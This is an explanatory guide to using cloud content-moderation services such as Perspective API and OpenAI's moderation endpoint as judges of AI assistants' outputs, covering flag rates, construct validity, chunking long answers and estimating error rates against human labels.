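# Using a Cloud Content-Moderation Service to Judge AI Outputs

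## What a hosted moderation service is and how it came to grade AI outputs

A hosted moderation service is a classifier for harmful content that runs on a vendor's servers. A customer's program sends it text and gets back numbers or labels for kinds of harm, such as hate, threats or sexual content. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run one. Google's is Perspective API, built by its subsidiary Jigsaw. It will shut down at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Customers can see what they send and receive, but the vendor owns the model and can retrain or withdraw it.

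Vendors built these services to screen text one item at a time. Google launched Perspective in 2017 for publishers with comment sections. Google's *When computers learn to swear* describes a trial at *The New York Times*, where a team was reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before posting them and only about a tenth of articles had comments. A publisher could use Perspective's scores to pick out comments for its moderators, or to show people how toxic a draft looked as they typed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise presents OpenAI's system as a classifier for "real-world content moderation".

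Providers have since added AI-generated text to the intended inputs. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists the prompts and outputs of generative models alongside online marketplaces, game chat rooms and school software, and AWS's *Trust and safety* describes similar uses for Amazon Comprehend, Amazon's text-analysis service. The purpose is still screening. In its moderation guide, OpenAI suggests that customers use the results to filter content, send a request to a human reviewer, or intervene with accounts that submit flagged material.

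A filter decides what happens to one text, while an evaluator who uses the same service as a judge (whatever assigns the verdicts in an evaluation) wants data for a claim about a model. If a filter wrongly holds back a newspaper comment, a moderator reviews and publishes it. In an evaluation of 10,000 answers, usually nobody checks the flags, so the wrong ones stay in the total. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Little is lost when a filter sends a refusal to review, but in an evaluation, careful refusals may raise a model's apparent rate of harm.

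### From a prompt to a flag rate

Suppose a team wants to know which of two assistants, A and B, gives fewer harmful answers. It collects 10,000 prompts and writes a script that does the following.

1. The script sends a prompt to assistant A and stores the answer.
2. It sends the answer to the moderation service. With Perspective this is a request called AnalyzeComment, which carries the text and the names of the attributes to score, such as toxicity.
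3. The service returns a score. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment comes back with a toxicity of 0.9 out of 1.
4. The script compares the score with a threshold, which is the score at which an answer counts as flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, an answer scored 0.9 gets a flag and an answer scored 0.3 does not.
5. When all the answers have scores, the team divides the number of flags by the number of answers. The result is the flag rate.

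The team then repeats the run for assistant B with the same prompts. The service flags 300 of A's answers (3.0%) and 240 of B's (2.4%). The team must then decide whether the lower rate means B is safer.

A few details of step 2 can change those numbers before anyone interprets them. Services limit how much text they accept. Azure AI Content Safety accepts 10,000 characters by default, and the customer must split anything longer. AWS accepts only English and caps each string at one kilobyte. Perspective's documentation omits its limit, but *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each input. That is enough for a newspaper comment, but a modern assistant can easily write ten times as much, so the score can miss harmful text later in the response.

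OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores. A script that treats a missing score as "not flagged" will understate the flag rate, especially for an assistant tested on a day with more failures. It is safer to count failed requests separately and retry them.

### What the services return

OpenAI's endpoint (the address to which programs send their requests) covers thirteen categories. They are harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, plus narrower versions of each, such as threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and graphic violence. The response gives each category a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. A separate field, `flagged`, is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful. A team running an evaluation can therefore use OpenAI's flags, which don't require it to choose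 a threshold, or set its own thresholds on the scores.

Azure AI Content Safety grades text in four harm categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. One text can fall into several categories. Each category gets a severity level from 0 to 7, rather than a score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes the level as a rating of how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. It gives "I hate cats" as an example of level 0 for hate, and "Some people just need to be slapped" as an example of level 3 for violence. Customers can also ask for a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, with each value covering two neighbouring levels. A team using the shorter scale cannot flag everything from level 3 upwards without also flagging level 2, because both levels come back as 2.

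Perspective scores text between 0 and 1 on several attributes. The main one is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The others in regular production are severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Perspective has no built-in cutoff for these scores, so every user has to pick one. Research papers mostly use only the toxicity score.

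A severity level and a score of the kind OpenAI returns look alike on a chart, but a severity level measures how serious the content is, while OpenAI describes its score as the model's confidence that the text contains content in the category. Amazon's service also returns confidence scores, and its documentation gives the example "You are so obtuse", which scores 0.92 for insult. The insult is mild, but the score is high because the classifier is nearly certain that the sentence is an insult. On a severity scale, it should land near the bottom however certain the classifier is. An evaluator who averages confidence scores and calls the result "how harmful the model is" has mistaken confidence for severity.

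Microsoft sells a second product that is easy to confuse with Azure AI Content Safety. The risk and safety evaluators in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, cover the same four harms, also on a scale from 0 to 7, along with other risks. But each evaluator is a hosted language model that Microsoft supplies with a definition of the risk, and it takes both the user's query and the assistant's response as input. It returns a severity level, a pass or fail, and a written reason. By default, any level above 3 fails. The service then reports the flag rate, the percentage of undesired content, as a "defect rate".

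The query can change the verdict. "Forty should be enough" is harmless as an answer about chairs for a wedding but alarming as an answer about sleeping pills. A classifier that receives only the answer has to score both the same. Foundry's evaluators were designed from the start to grade models, while Azure AI Content Safety was designed to screen content. If a report says only "we used Microsoft's content safety tool", readers can't tell which kind of measurement it contains.

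### False alarms and misses

Whatever the format, the service either flags each answer or doesn't. It can mistakenly flag a harmless answer or fail to flag a harmful one. "Harmful" here means harmful by the evaluator's definition, which may differ from the vendor's. The table uses invented numbers to show how A's 300 flags might break down.

| Assistant A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
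| Harmful answers | 160 | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Harmless answers | 140 (false alarms) | 9,660 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The harm rate is the share of all answers that are harmful, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2.0%. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of harmful answers that the judge does not flag, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags, here 140 out of 9,800, or about 1.4%.

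Although A's false-alarm rate is only 1.4%, nearly half of its flags are false alarms, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. This is normal when the model under test behaves well most of the time.

Suppose B, again with invented numbers, gives 220 harmful answers and 9,780 harmless ones. The service again misses 20% of the harmful answers, so it catches 176, and it wrongly flags only 64 of the harmless ones, for a total of 240 flags. B then has a lower flag rate than A (2.4% against 3.0%) but a higher harm rate (2.2% against 2.0%).

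For such a reversal to happen, the service must raise more false alarms on A, and an ordinary difference in style could cause that. If A refuses dangerous requests with a paragraph on why they are dangerous, while B only says that it can't help, A's refusals contain far more of the words that trigger a classifier. So the team can't tell which assistant is safer from the counts of 300 and 240 alone. It also needs to know *f* and *m* for each assistant.

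### From comment sections to benchmarks

Researchers began using Perspective to judge language models within a few years of its launch, and were already doing so by February 2021. The service was then handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), nearly all of them presumably from comment systems and the like.

The turning point was *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built to measure how readily language models produce abusive text. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal score bands, so that mild and vicious sentences were equally common. They split each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as a prompt. Five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, and Perspective scored the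 continuations.

The researchers used an automated tool because there was too much text for human annotators; one part of the project alone scored at least 80 gigabytes. They also compared their own judgements with Perspective's, which agreed on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance, but one would expect lower agreement on GPT-2's text from a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites.

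Papers that use this dataset summarise the scores in three ways. Write *s<sub>ij</sub>* for the toxicity score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, with *N* prompts and *k* continuations of each. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5:

$$\text{toxic fraction}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[s_{ij}>0.5]$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the *k* continuations scores above 0.5:

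$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j}s_{ij}>0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst score for each prompt and averages those, with no threshold involved:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}s_{ij}$$

Toxic fraction is an ordinary flag rate at a threshold of 0.5. The other two metrics describe the worst of several continuations, so they grow with the number of continuations. If each of a model's continuations has an independent 3% chance of scoring above 0.5, its toxic fraction is 3% however many it writes. Its toxicity probability is 1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup>, or about 14%, with five continuations per prompt, and 1 − 0.97<sup>25</sup>, or about 53%, with twenty-five. Real prompts differ in how risky they are, which lowers the last two figures. Gehman and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.48 for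 GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, which means that for about half of the prompts at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, not that half of the continuations were toxic.

Two years later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used Perspective in a much larger benchmark, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models and ran Perspective over the output of every core task that involved generating text. Those realistic tasks produced very little toxicity, so they also used RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD, a set of more neutral prompts taken from the opening words of Wikipedia articles. They acknowledged that newer detectors might have been better, but chose Perspective because researchers had studied it extensively and knew its faults. That is a reasonable argument for choosing Perspective over an untested rival, but it doesn't show that the known faults were small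 enough for ranking models.

HELM's figures also do not match those of papers that followed the original protocol, even for measures with the same names. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists the differences. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of the original 25. It used Perspective's score for the first section of text that the service picks out, instead of its score for the whole text. It also counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by five, so a model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times got a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt instead of 100%.

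By 2026 the practice was common enough for researchers to survey. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, by labelling their outputs or, in some attack tests, flagging potentially offensive inputs. Another 83 treated it as a baseline to test or compare against, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued the tool itself.

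They attribute Perspective's spread mostly to practical advantages. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and returned a single number that was easy to put in a table. It was also better documented than most commercial rivals. After RealToxicityPrompts and HELM adopted it, researchers who chose a different judge could not compare their results with the published ones, so later papers tended to use Perspective as well. The figure of 61 is probably low because the search could not retrieve the full text of 57 candidate papers. It also covers only Perspective, so it omits papers that graded models only with OpenAI's endpoint or Microsoft's services.

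## Does the service measure the harm you want to count?

The 3.0% and 2.4% for assistants A and B measure how often the service flags their outputs. They are useful measures of harm only if the service detects roughly what the team means by harm. Social scientists call this construct validity, and Hartmann and colleagues judge Perspective by the steps they use to establish construct validity. The evaluator starts with a concept, a broad and often disputed notion such as "harm". The evaluator then narrows it to a construct, an explicit definition of the property to be measured, and finally chooses an instrument, the procedure that gives each text a score or label. An instrument has construct validity if theory and evidence support the assumption that its output captures the construct.

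Suppose the team decides that an answer is harmful if it abuses or threatens someone, gives advice likely to injure the user or another person, helps with a crime, makes a serious false claim, or reveals private information. Another team might reasonably leave out false claims. A team that uses the service without first defining harm adopts the vendor's definition without examining it.

### Mapping a definition onto a vendor's categories

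The team can do most of the comparison from published descriptions, before it sends any answers to the service. The table compares parts of the team's definition of harm with OpenAI's and Microsoft's category descriptions. "Match" means only that the definition and the category description agree. Finding out whether the classifier catches the content requires testing it against human labels.

| Harm the team wants to count | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Microsoft Foundry's risk and safety evaluators |
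|---|---|---|
| Threatening a person | Match (threatening harassment) | Match (violence) |
| Hatred of an ethnic or religious group | Match (hate) | Match (hate and unfairness) |
| Advice on how to shoplift | Match (illicit advice) | Gap |
| Praise for a mass killing | Partial (violence, which covers any depiction) | Match (violence, top severity levels) |
| Dangerous medical advice | Gap, unless it concerns self-harm | Gap, unless it concerns self-harm |
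| Serious false claims | Gap | Partial (only unfounded inferences about a person) |
| Revealing private information | Gap | Partial (a preview feature, only for agents that use tools) |

When a category only partly matches the harm, it also flags content the team doesn't want to count. OpenAI's violence category covers any text that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so it includes an accurate account of the Battle of Waterloo. One of its self-harm categories covers speakers who are harming themselves or intend to, which is useful for checking users' messages but rarely applies to what an assistant writes. The team can avoid some of this by counting flags only in the categories it needs and ignoring the overall `flagged` field, but it still has to read the definitions closely. For example, OpenAI classes hateful content about chess players as harassment because they are not a protected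 group, so a team that counts only the hate category will miss it.

Gaps put a floor under the miss rate. Let *g* be the share of harmful answers that fall outside all of the vendor's categories, and *m<sub>c</sub>* the miss rate on the rest. If the service never flags an uncovered answer by luck, the overall miss rate is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,m_c$$

In the invented figures for assistant A, the service missed 40 of 200 harmful answers. Suppose 30 of those 40 were bad medical advice, which the service has no category for. Then *g* is 15%, and the service missed 10 of the 170 harmful answers its categories cover, or about 6%. A better classifier with the same categories could remove those 10 misses but not the other 30. If assistant B is polite but careless about medicine, and A is rude but careful about it, the service will make B look safer than it is.

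### What Perspective means by toxicity

Even a category that seems to match can rest on labels that follow a different definition. Under Perspective API's public definition, a toxic comment must be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave a discussion. The crowd workers who labelled the training data, however, could rate a comment as toxic on either ground. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that their instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

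The two rules can give very different totals. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 80 are rude and 50 are likely to drive someone away, with 30 in both groups. Then 30 comments are toxic under the public definition, which requires both conditions, and 100 are toxic under the instructions, which require only one. "Only an idiot puts pineapple on pizza" is rude but wouldn't drive anyone away among friends. "I would rather not discuss this with someone your age" is polite but may well end the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read.

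The workers were also guessing whether a comment would make someone leave, and nobody checked whether anyone did. Later studies suggest that toxic comments often don't make people leave.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran a field experiment with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. It used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, with nearly the same definition of toxicity. That half spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, and a combined index of their activity on the three platforms also fell slightly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if toxicity drove people away. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more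 likely to open the comments. They may not have enjoyed reading them, and the researchers warn against treating engagement as a sign of well-being.

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to Usenet. As conversations went on, fewer different people took part, but the share of toxic comments stayed about the same. Participation fell in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads. The study is observational, and the researchers used Perspective to decide which comments were toxic, so it can't show what results a better measure of hostility would have given.

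Being the target of a toxic comment seems to matter. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) examined comments on editors' personal talk pages, where comments are usually addressed to the editor. It compared editors who received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who received a non-toxic one. On English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with about 1.2 fewer active days over the next 100 days. Newcomers who received one after their first or second contribution were also much less likely to continue. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel could have caused both the comment and the departure, but editors have said in surveys that harassment made them stop contributing.

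These results are compatible if toxicity repels its target and attracts onlookers. In that case, whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" depends on the reader as well as the text, so a score computed from the text alone can't fully measure it.

The definition fits AI assistants even less well. A private chat has no other participants to drive away, and a user who asks for help with a burglary and gets it has no reason to leave.

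### Borrowing a toxicity score for another construct

Researchers have often used Perspective's toxicity score to study something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues accept some substitutions, such as using the identity attack score to measure hate speech, if researchers acknowledge the difference. They object mainly to studies of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models that report toxicity as though it were the same thing.

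One of their examples is *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which used a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found that incivility rose 23% over a decade. Toxicity and incivility overlap, but a politician can politely accuse opponents of treason, or swear while praising a football team.

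Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested the substitution directly. They compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility and, as Hartmann and colleagues report, got a maximum F1 of 0.33. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really have the property, and recall is the share of items with the property that the judge flags, which equals 1 − *m*. F1 is their harmonic mean:

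$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of correct flags, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. A perfect judge scores 1. For assistant A, with 160 correct flags, 140 false alarms and 40 misses, precision is 0.53, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.64. An F1 of one third means the judge makes four errors (false alarms or misses) for every correct flag. Frimer and colleagues got 0.33 at the best threshold, so they could not have solved the problem by choosing a different one.

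F1 also depends on how common the property is. If a fifth of A's answers were harmful instead of 2%, the same false-alarm and miss rates would give an F1 of 0.86. So if uncivil tweets were rare, some of the low score is due to their rarity rather than to a mismatch between toxicity and incivility. A poor score on individual tweets does not refute the 23% rise either, because a noisy measure can still detect a trend if its error rates stay constant. But an F1 of 0.33 is low enough that anyone who wants to use toxicity as a measure of incivility should have to show that the error rates do stay constant. The score is weak evidence about how well Perspective measures toxicity itself.

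### Harmful subjects and harmful answers

Moderation categories mostly describe what a text is about, while an evaluator usually cares about what the assistant did. Refusals show this difference most clearly. The example below uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompt | Answer | Violence score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My flatmate keeps eating my yoghurt. Should I threaten to break his fingers? | No. That is a threat of violence, and if you broke his fingers you could go to prison. Try putting your name on the pot. | 0.62 (flagged) | No |
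| The same | Yes, that should stop him. | 0.03 | Yes |
| Can I clean the shower with bleach and vinegar together? | No. They give off chlorine, a poisonous gas that burns the lungs and can kill you. | 0.55 (flagged) | No |
| The same | Yes, it works well. | 0.01 | Yes |

A classifier that gave these scores would arguably be working correctly, because the careful answers mention injury and death, which OpenAI's violence category covers, while the short ones contain nothing violent. OpenAI's guide, which warns about flagged refusals, recommends treating scores as signals for the customer's own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. An evaluator who counts every flag as a harmful answer makes the same kind of automatic decision 10,000 times.

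The same confusion affects people who quote abuse to reject it, a kind of counterspeech that Hartmann and colleagues list among the texts Perspective gets wrong. Classifiers can also misread jokes. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) give the example of ToxicBERT, an openly available classifier that mistakes a joking death threat about unwashed dishes for a real one.

Microsoft's Foundry evaluators partly separate subject from behaviour. Their definitions are very broad, with pregnancy and romantic relationships included in the sexual category and weapons manufacturers in the violence category. But the severity level depends on how the text treats the subject. Advice on vitamins in pregnancy should score 0 or 1, and in Microsoft's sample output a refusal scores 0 for violence and passes. However, levels 2 and 3 for hate include content that defends a social group or describes it positively.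 Such content passes at the default threshold, but a team that averages severity levels would count a defence of refugees as worse than saying nothing about them.

Refusals alone could explain the gap between A and B. Suppose each assistant refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. If the service flags 8% of A's long, explanatory refusals and 1% of B's curt ones, A gets 80 flags for refusing and B gets 10. That difference of 70 is larger than the overall gap of 60. Sorting the answers into refusals and attempts to help, by hand or with a separate classifier, and reporting a flag rate for each group would help test this explanation. If A's flag rate is no longer higher among the attempts to help, the service has mainly measured how A words its refusals.

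### Scoring an answer without its prompt

The two short answers in the table are harmful only because of the questions before them, which an answer-only service never receives. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, and Rieder and Skop report that the crowd workers who labelled comments didn't see the surrounding conversation either.

Context also affects human judgements. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) found in controlled experiments that people judged a higher share of comments toxic when they could see the context. Scoring an assistant's answers alone can either undercount or overcount harm. "You are a worthless little man" is abuse if the user asked for help with a tax form, but not if the user asked for a villain's line in a school play.

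Scoring the prompt and answer together creates a different problem, because the user's words then raise the assistant's score. The service may flag a hostile prompt followed by a courteous refusal, whichever assistant wrote the refusal. Since A and B answer the same prompts, both get the same kind of false alarm, which makes real differences between them harder to see. When OpenAI returns moderation results with a generated response, it can give separate results for the input and output, which at least stops a team from blaming the assistant for what the user wrote.

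A judge that takes the prompt and the answer as separate inputs, as Foundry's evaluators do, suits this job better. A team that has to use an answer-only service can catch some of what the service misses by having someone read the very short answers, perhaps those under twenty words, alongside their prompts. There will usually be few enough to read in an afternoon.

### Long answers

An answer may also be too long for the service to score in full. Perspective has a limit of 501 characters, or about 80 words of English, a finding that Hartmann and colleagues credit to Talas and Hutchings (2023). If a 3,000-character answer contains one harmful sentence at a random position, that sentence falls in the scored part about one time in six, so the service misses at least 83% of such answers however good its model is. The true miss rate may be higher, since assistants often open with pleasantries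 or a disclaimer. A team can test any service for silent truncation by adding an obvious insult to the end of a long harmless text and checking whether the score changes.

The usual remedy is to split a long answer into chunks and score each one. The team then has to combine the scores into a single verdict, normally by taking the highest score or the average.

The average dilutes harm. If one chunk out of ten scores 0.9 and the others score 0.05, the mean is 0.135, far below a threshold of 0.5. In general, if one chunk gets the highest possible score of 1 and the other *n* − 1 chunks score 0.05, the mean exceeds 0.5 only when

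$$\frac{1+0.05(n-1)}{n}>0.5$$

which holds only when *n* is 2 or less. From three chunks upwards, a single harmful passage cannot get the answer flagged. An assistant could lower its flag rate under this rule just by padding its answers.

Taking the maximum avoids this but penalises longer answers. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that a harmless answer of *n* chunks gets flagged is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 1% for one chunk, 9.6% for ten and 18% for twenty. An assistant that writes long answers will therefore get more false alarms than an equally harmless one that writes short answers.

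Very small chunks make this worse. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot filter that removed common words from each answer, scored every remaining two-word and three-word fragment with Perspective, and acted on the highest score. Fragments that short lose the meaning of the original sentence, as when "hates Belgians" is taken from "No reasonable person hates Belgians". When the score fell in a middle band, users could choose to see the answer anyway. They did so every time, and in 68% of cases they agreed to loosen the filter for similar content. The pilot had 30 volunteers, all from Google DeepMind, and the researchers deliberately set the threshold low so the filter would trigger often. Still, the results suggest that many of the fragments did not bother the people the filter was protecting.

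The team should choose between the two rules based on what it wants to measure. The maximum is the right rule if an answer counts as harmful when any part of it is harmful, as in the team's definition. The mean suits a question about overall tone, such as whether a customer-service assistant is generally civil. Either way, the team should split answers at sentence boundaries, overlap neighbouring chunks so that a warning stays with what it warns about, and report the chunk size. It should also compare A and B on answers of similar length, because otherwise a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in harm.

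### Where a narrow measure is enough

The scores can still be useful. Jigsaw explained that it chose the word "toxicity" over "abuse" or "hate speech" for practical and scientific reasons, and it advised against fully automated moderation and against using scores to judge a person's character. If a company mainly wants to know whether its support assistant is rude to customers, a toxicity score is close to what it needs. The company can accurately report the share of replies that score above 0.5 for toxicity, whether or not rudeness drives people out of discussions, but reporting the same number under the heading "safety" would be misleading.

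An even narrower construct can still be useful. Rieder and Skop describe a second group of Perspective models, trained on comments that moderators at *The New York Times* had accepted or rejected. One estimates how likely those moderators would be to reject a comment. Its score reflects all of the newspaper's habits and preferences, but the score's meaning is clear, and other news outlets have used the model to promote high-quality discussion.

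Hartmann and colleagues also caution that the many faults they list do not prove Perspective was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published model documentation, training data and its own tests for bias, which gave critics far more to examine than closed competitors did.

Some studies rely less on the scores. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, tested whether language models could identify harmful YouTube videos. They took the correct answers from a majority vote of crowd workers, domain experts and a language model, and used toxicity scores from Perspective and OpenAI only to group the videos by severity and study the errors. An error in a score could not change which videos counted as harmful. But even this use requires checking what the scores measure. Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and neither it nor OpenAI's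 score was designed to measure severity.

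## Checking the service's verdicts against people's

Comparing category definitions shows which harms a service should catch. To estimate the service's false-alarm rate *f* and miss rate *m*, the team needs people to label each answer in a sample as harmful or harmless.

### Collecting the labels

The team first turns its definition of harm into a written labelling guide. Most arguments will be about borderline cases, such as an explanation of how to pick a lock, given to a user who says the lock is on their own shed. The guide should settle as many of these cases as possible in advance. A trial run on about fifty answers will reveal more borderline cases. The team can then revise the guide and leave those fifty answers out of the final sample.

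The answers have to come from the assistant under test, because a service's error rates depend on who wrote the text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, sometimes using jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and labelled the results by hand. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of the harmless texts from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4, so *f* was about 19% for GPT-3.5 and 54% for GPT-4. Profanity appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's.

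Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with language models that judge whether exam answers are correct. Fiedler measures a judge by Youden's *J*, which equals 1 − *f* − *m*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. On maths questions, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. A team can't tell in advance how large the gap will be, so it needs labels for both A and B.

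At least two people should label each answer independently. They should see the prompt and the whole answer, but not the service's score, since someone who knows that an answer scored 0.97 will look harder for something wrong with it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to supply the first labels for a test set of prompts and answers about finance, medicine and law. Bank employees then checked the finance items with the models' label on the screen, and agreed with it almost every time. This design can't show whether the models were excellent or the employees tended to accept a label that was already there.

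The sample must include unflagged answers, because all the misses are among them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged that 83.7% of the posts moderated by the social network Bluesky were unsafe, compared with only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts. The first figure suggests that Bluesky's moderation is usually right when it acts, but doesn't show how many unsafe posts it missed.

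### Measuring agreement between labellers

If two people often disagree about which answers are harmful, their labels are a poor standard for judging anything else. The obvious check is the share of answers on which they agree, but two people can agree often by luck, especially when nearly all the answers are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each person assigned the same number of "harmful" labels but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

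Suppose two people label A's 300 flagged answers as follows.

| | Second person: harmful | Second person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: harmful | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| First person: harmless | 12 | 180 | 192 |
| Total | 102 | 198 | 300 |

The two people agree on 270 of 300 answers, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.90. The first person calls 36% of the answers harmful and the second 34%. By chance they would both choose "harmful" 0.36 × 0.34 of the time and both choose "harmless" 0.64 × 0.66 of the time, which makes *p<sub>e</sub>* about 0.54. Kappa is therefore about 0.78.

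Researchers usually call a kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", though these names are only conventions. The Bluesky researchers got 0.81 with two labellers and a third person to settle disagreements, which is a reasonable target for this kind of work.

Kappa is especially useful when harm is rare. Suppose the same two people label 1,000 unflagged answers. They agree that 993 are harmless and 3 are harmful, and each marks 2 more as harmful that the other marks as harmless. They agree on 99.6% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.60. Two people who marked everything harmless without reading it would agree 100% of the time, and their kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The 0.60 is imprecise because it depends on only the seven answers that at least one person marked as harmful.

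Agreement can also vary with the model that wrote the text. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two labellers. It was 0.96 for texts from GPT-4 but 0.61 for texts from OPT, an older and smaller model. If people find one assistant's answers harder to label than another's, the team should report agreement for each assistant separately.

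One reason to compare the service with people, even if using another classifier would be cheaper, is that classifiers can disagree and their flags don't show which is right. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Their average flag rates were fairly close, at 14%, 17% and 20%, but the kappas between pairs of them were only 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66, so they were often flagging different answers.

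### Estimating the error rates for assistant A

The earlier breakdown of A's 300 flags assumed that somebody already knew which answers were harmful. In practice, the team has to find out, and precision may turn out to be lower. A third person reads the 30 flagged answers on which the first two disagreed and calls 13 of them harmful. Together with the 90 that the first two agreed were harmful, that makes 103 harmful answers and 197 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 103 out of 300, or about 34%, which means that about two out of three flags are false alarms.

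Labelling all 9,700 unflagged answers would take too long, so the team labels the random sample of 1,000. After the third person has settled the four disputes, 5 of the 1,000 are harmful. If the same share holds for all 9,700, the service missed about 49 harmful answers. The error rates are then

$$m\approx\frac{49}{103+49}\approx 32\%\qquad\qquad f\approx\frac{197}{197+9{,}651}\approx 2.0\%$$

where 9,651 is the number of unflagged answers left after removing the 49 misses.

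The service's overall accuracy is about 97.5%, lower than the 98.5% a judge would get by never flagging anything. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, as *Safety-Flag* (2026) points out.

#### How certain are these figures?

The estimate of *f* is fairly firm because the team counted every false alarm. For these 10,000 answers, *f* is 2.0% almost regardless of the number of misses. If the team treats the 10,000 as a sample of everything A might write, the 95% interval is about 1.7% to 2.3%.

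The estimate of *m* rests on five misses found in 1,000 answers. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.16%, or about 16 to 113 misses among the 9,700. So after 1,300 labels, the team knows only that the service misses between 13% (16 out of 119) and 52% (113 out of 216) of A's harmful answers. Without the interval, it should quote no figure more precise than 30%. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), most evaluations that use a language model as judge give a single estimate with no interval. Leaving out the interval matters more once the team uses *f* and *m* to correct the flag rate, because the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty.

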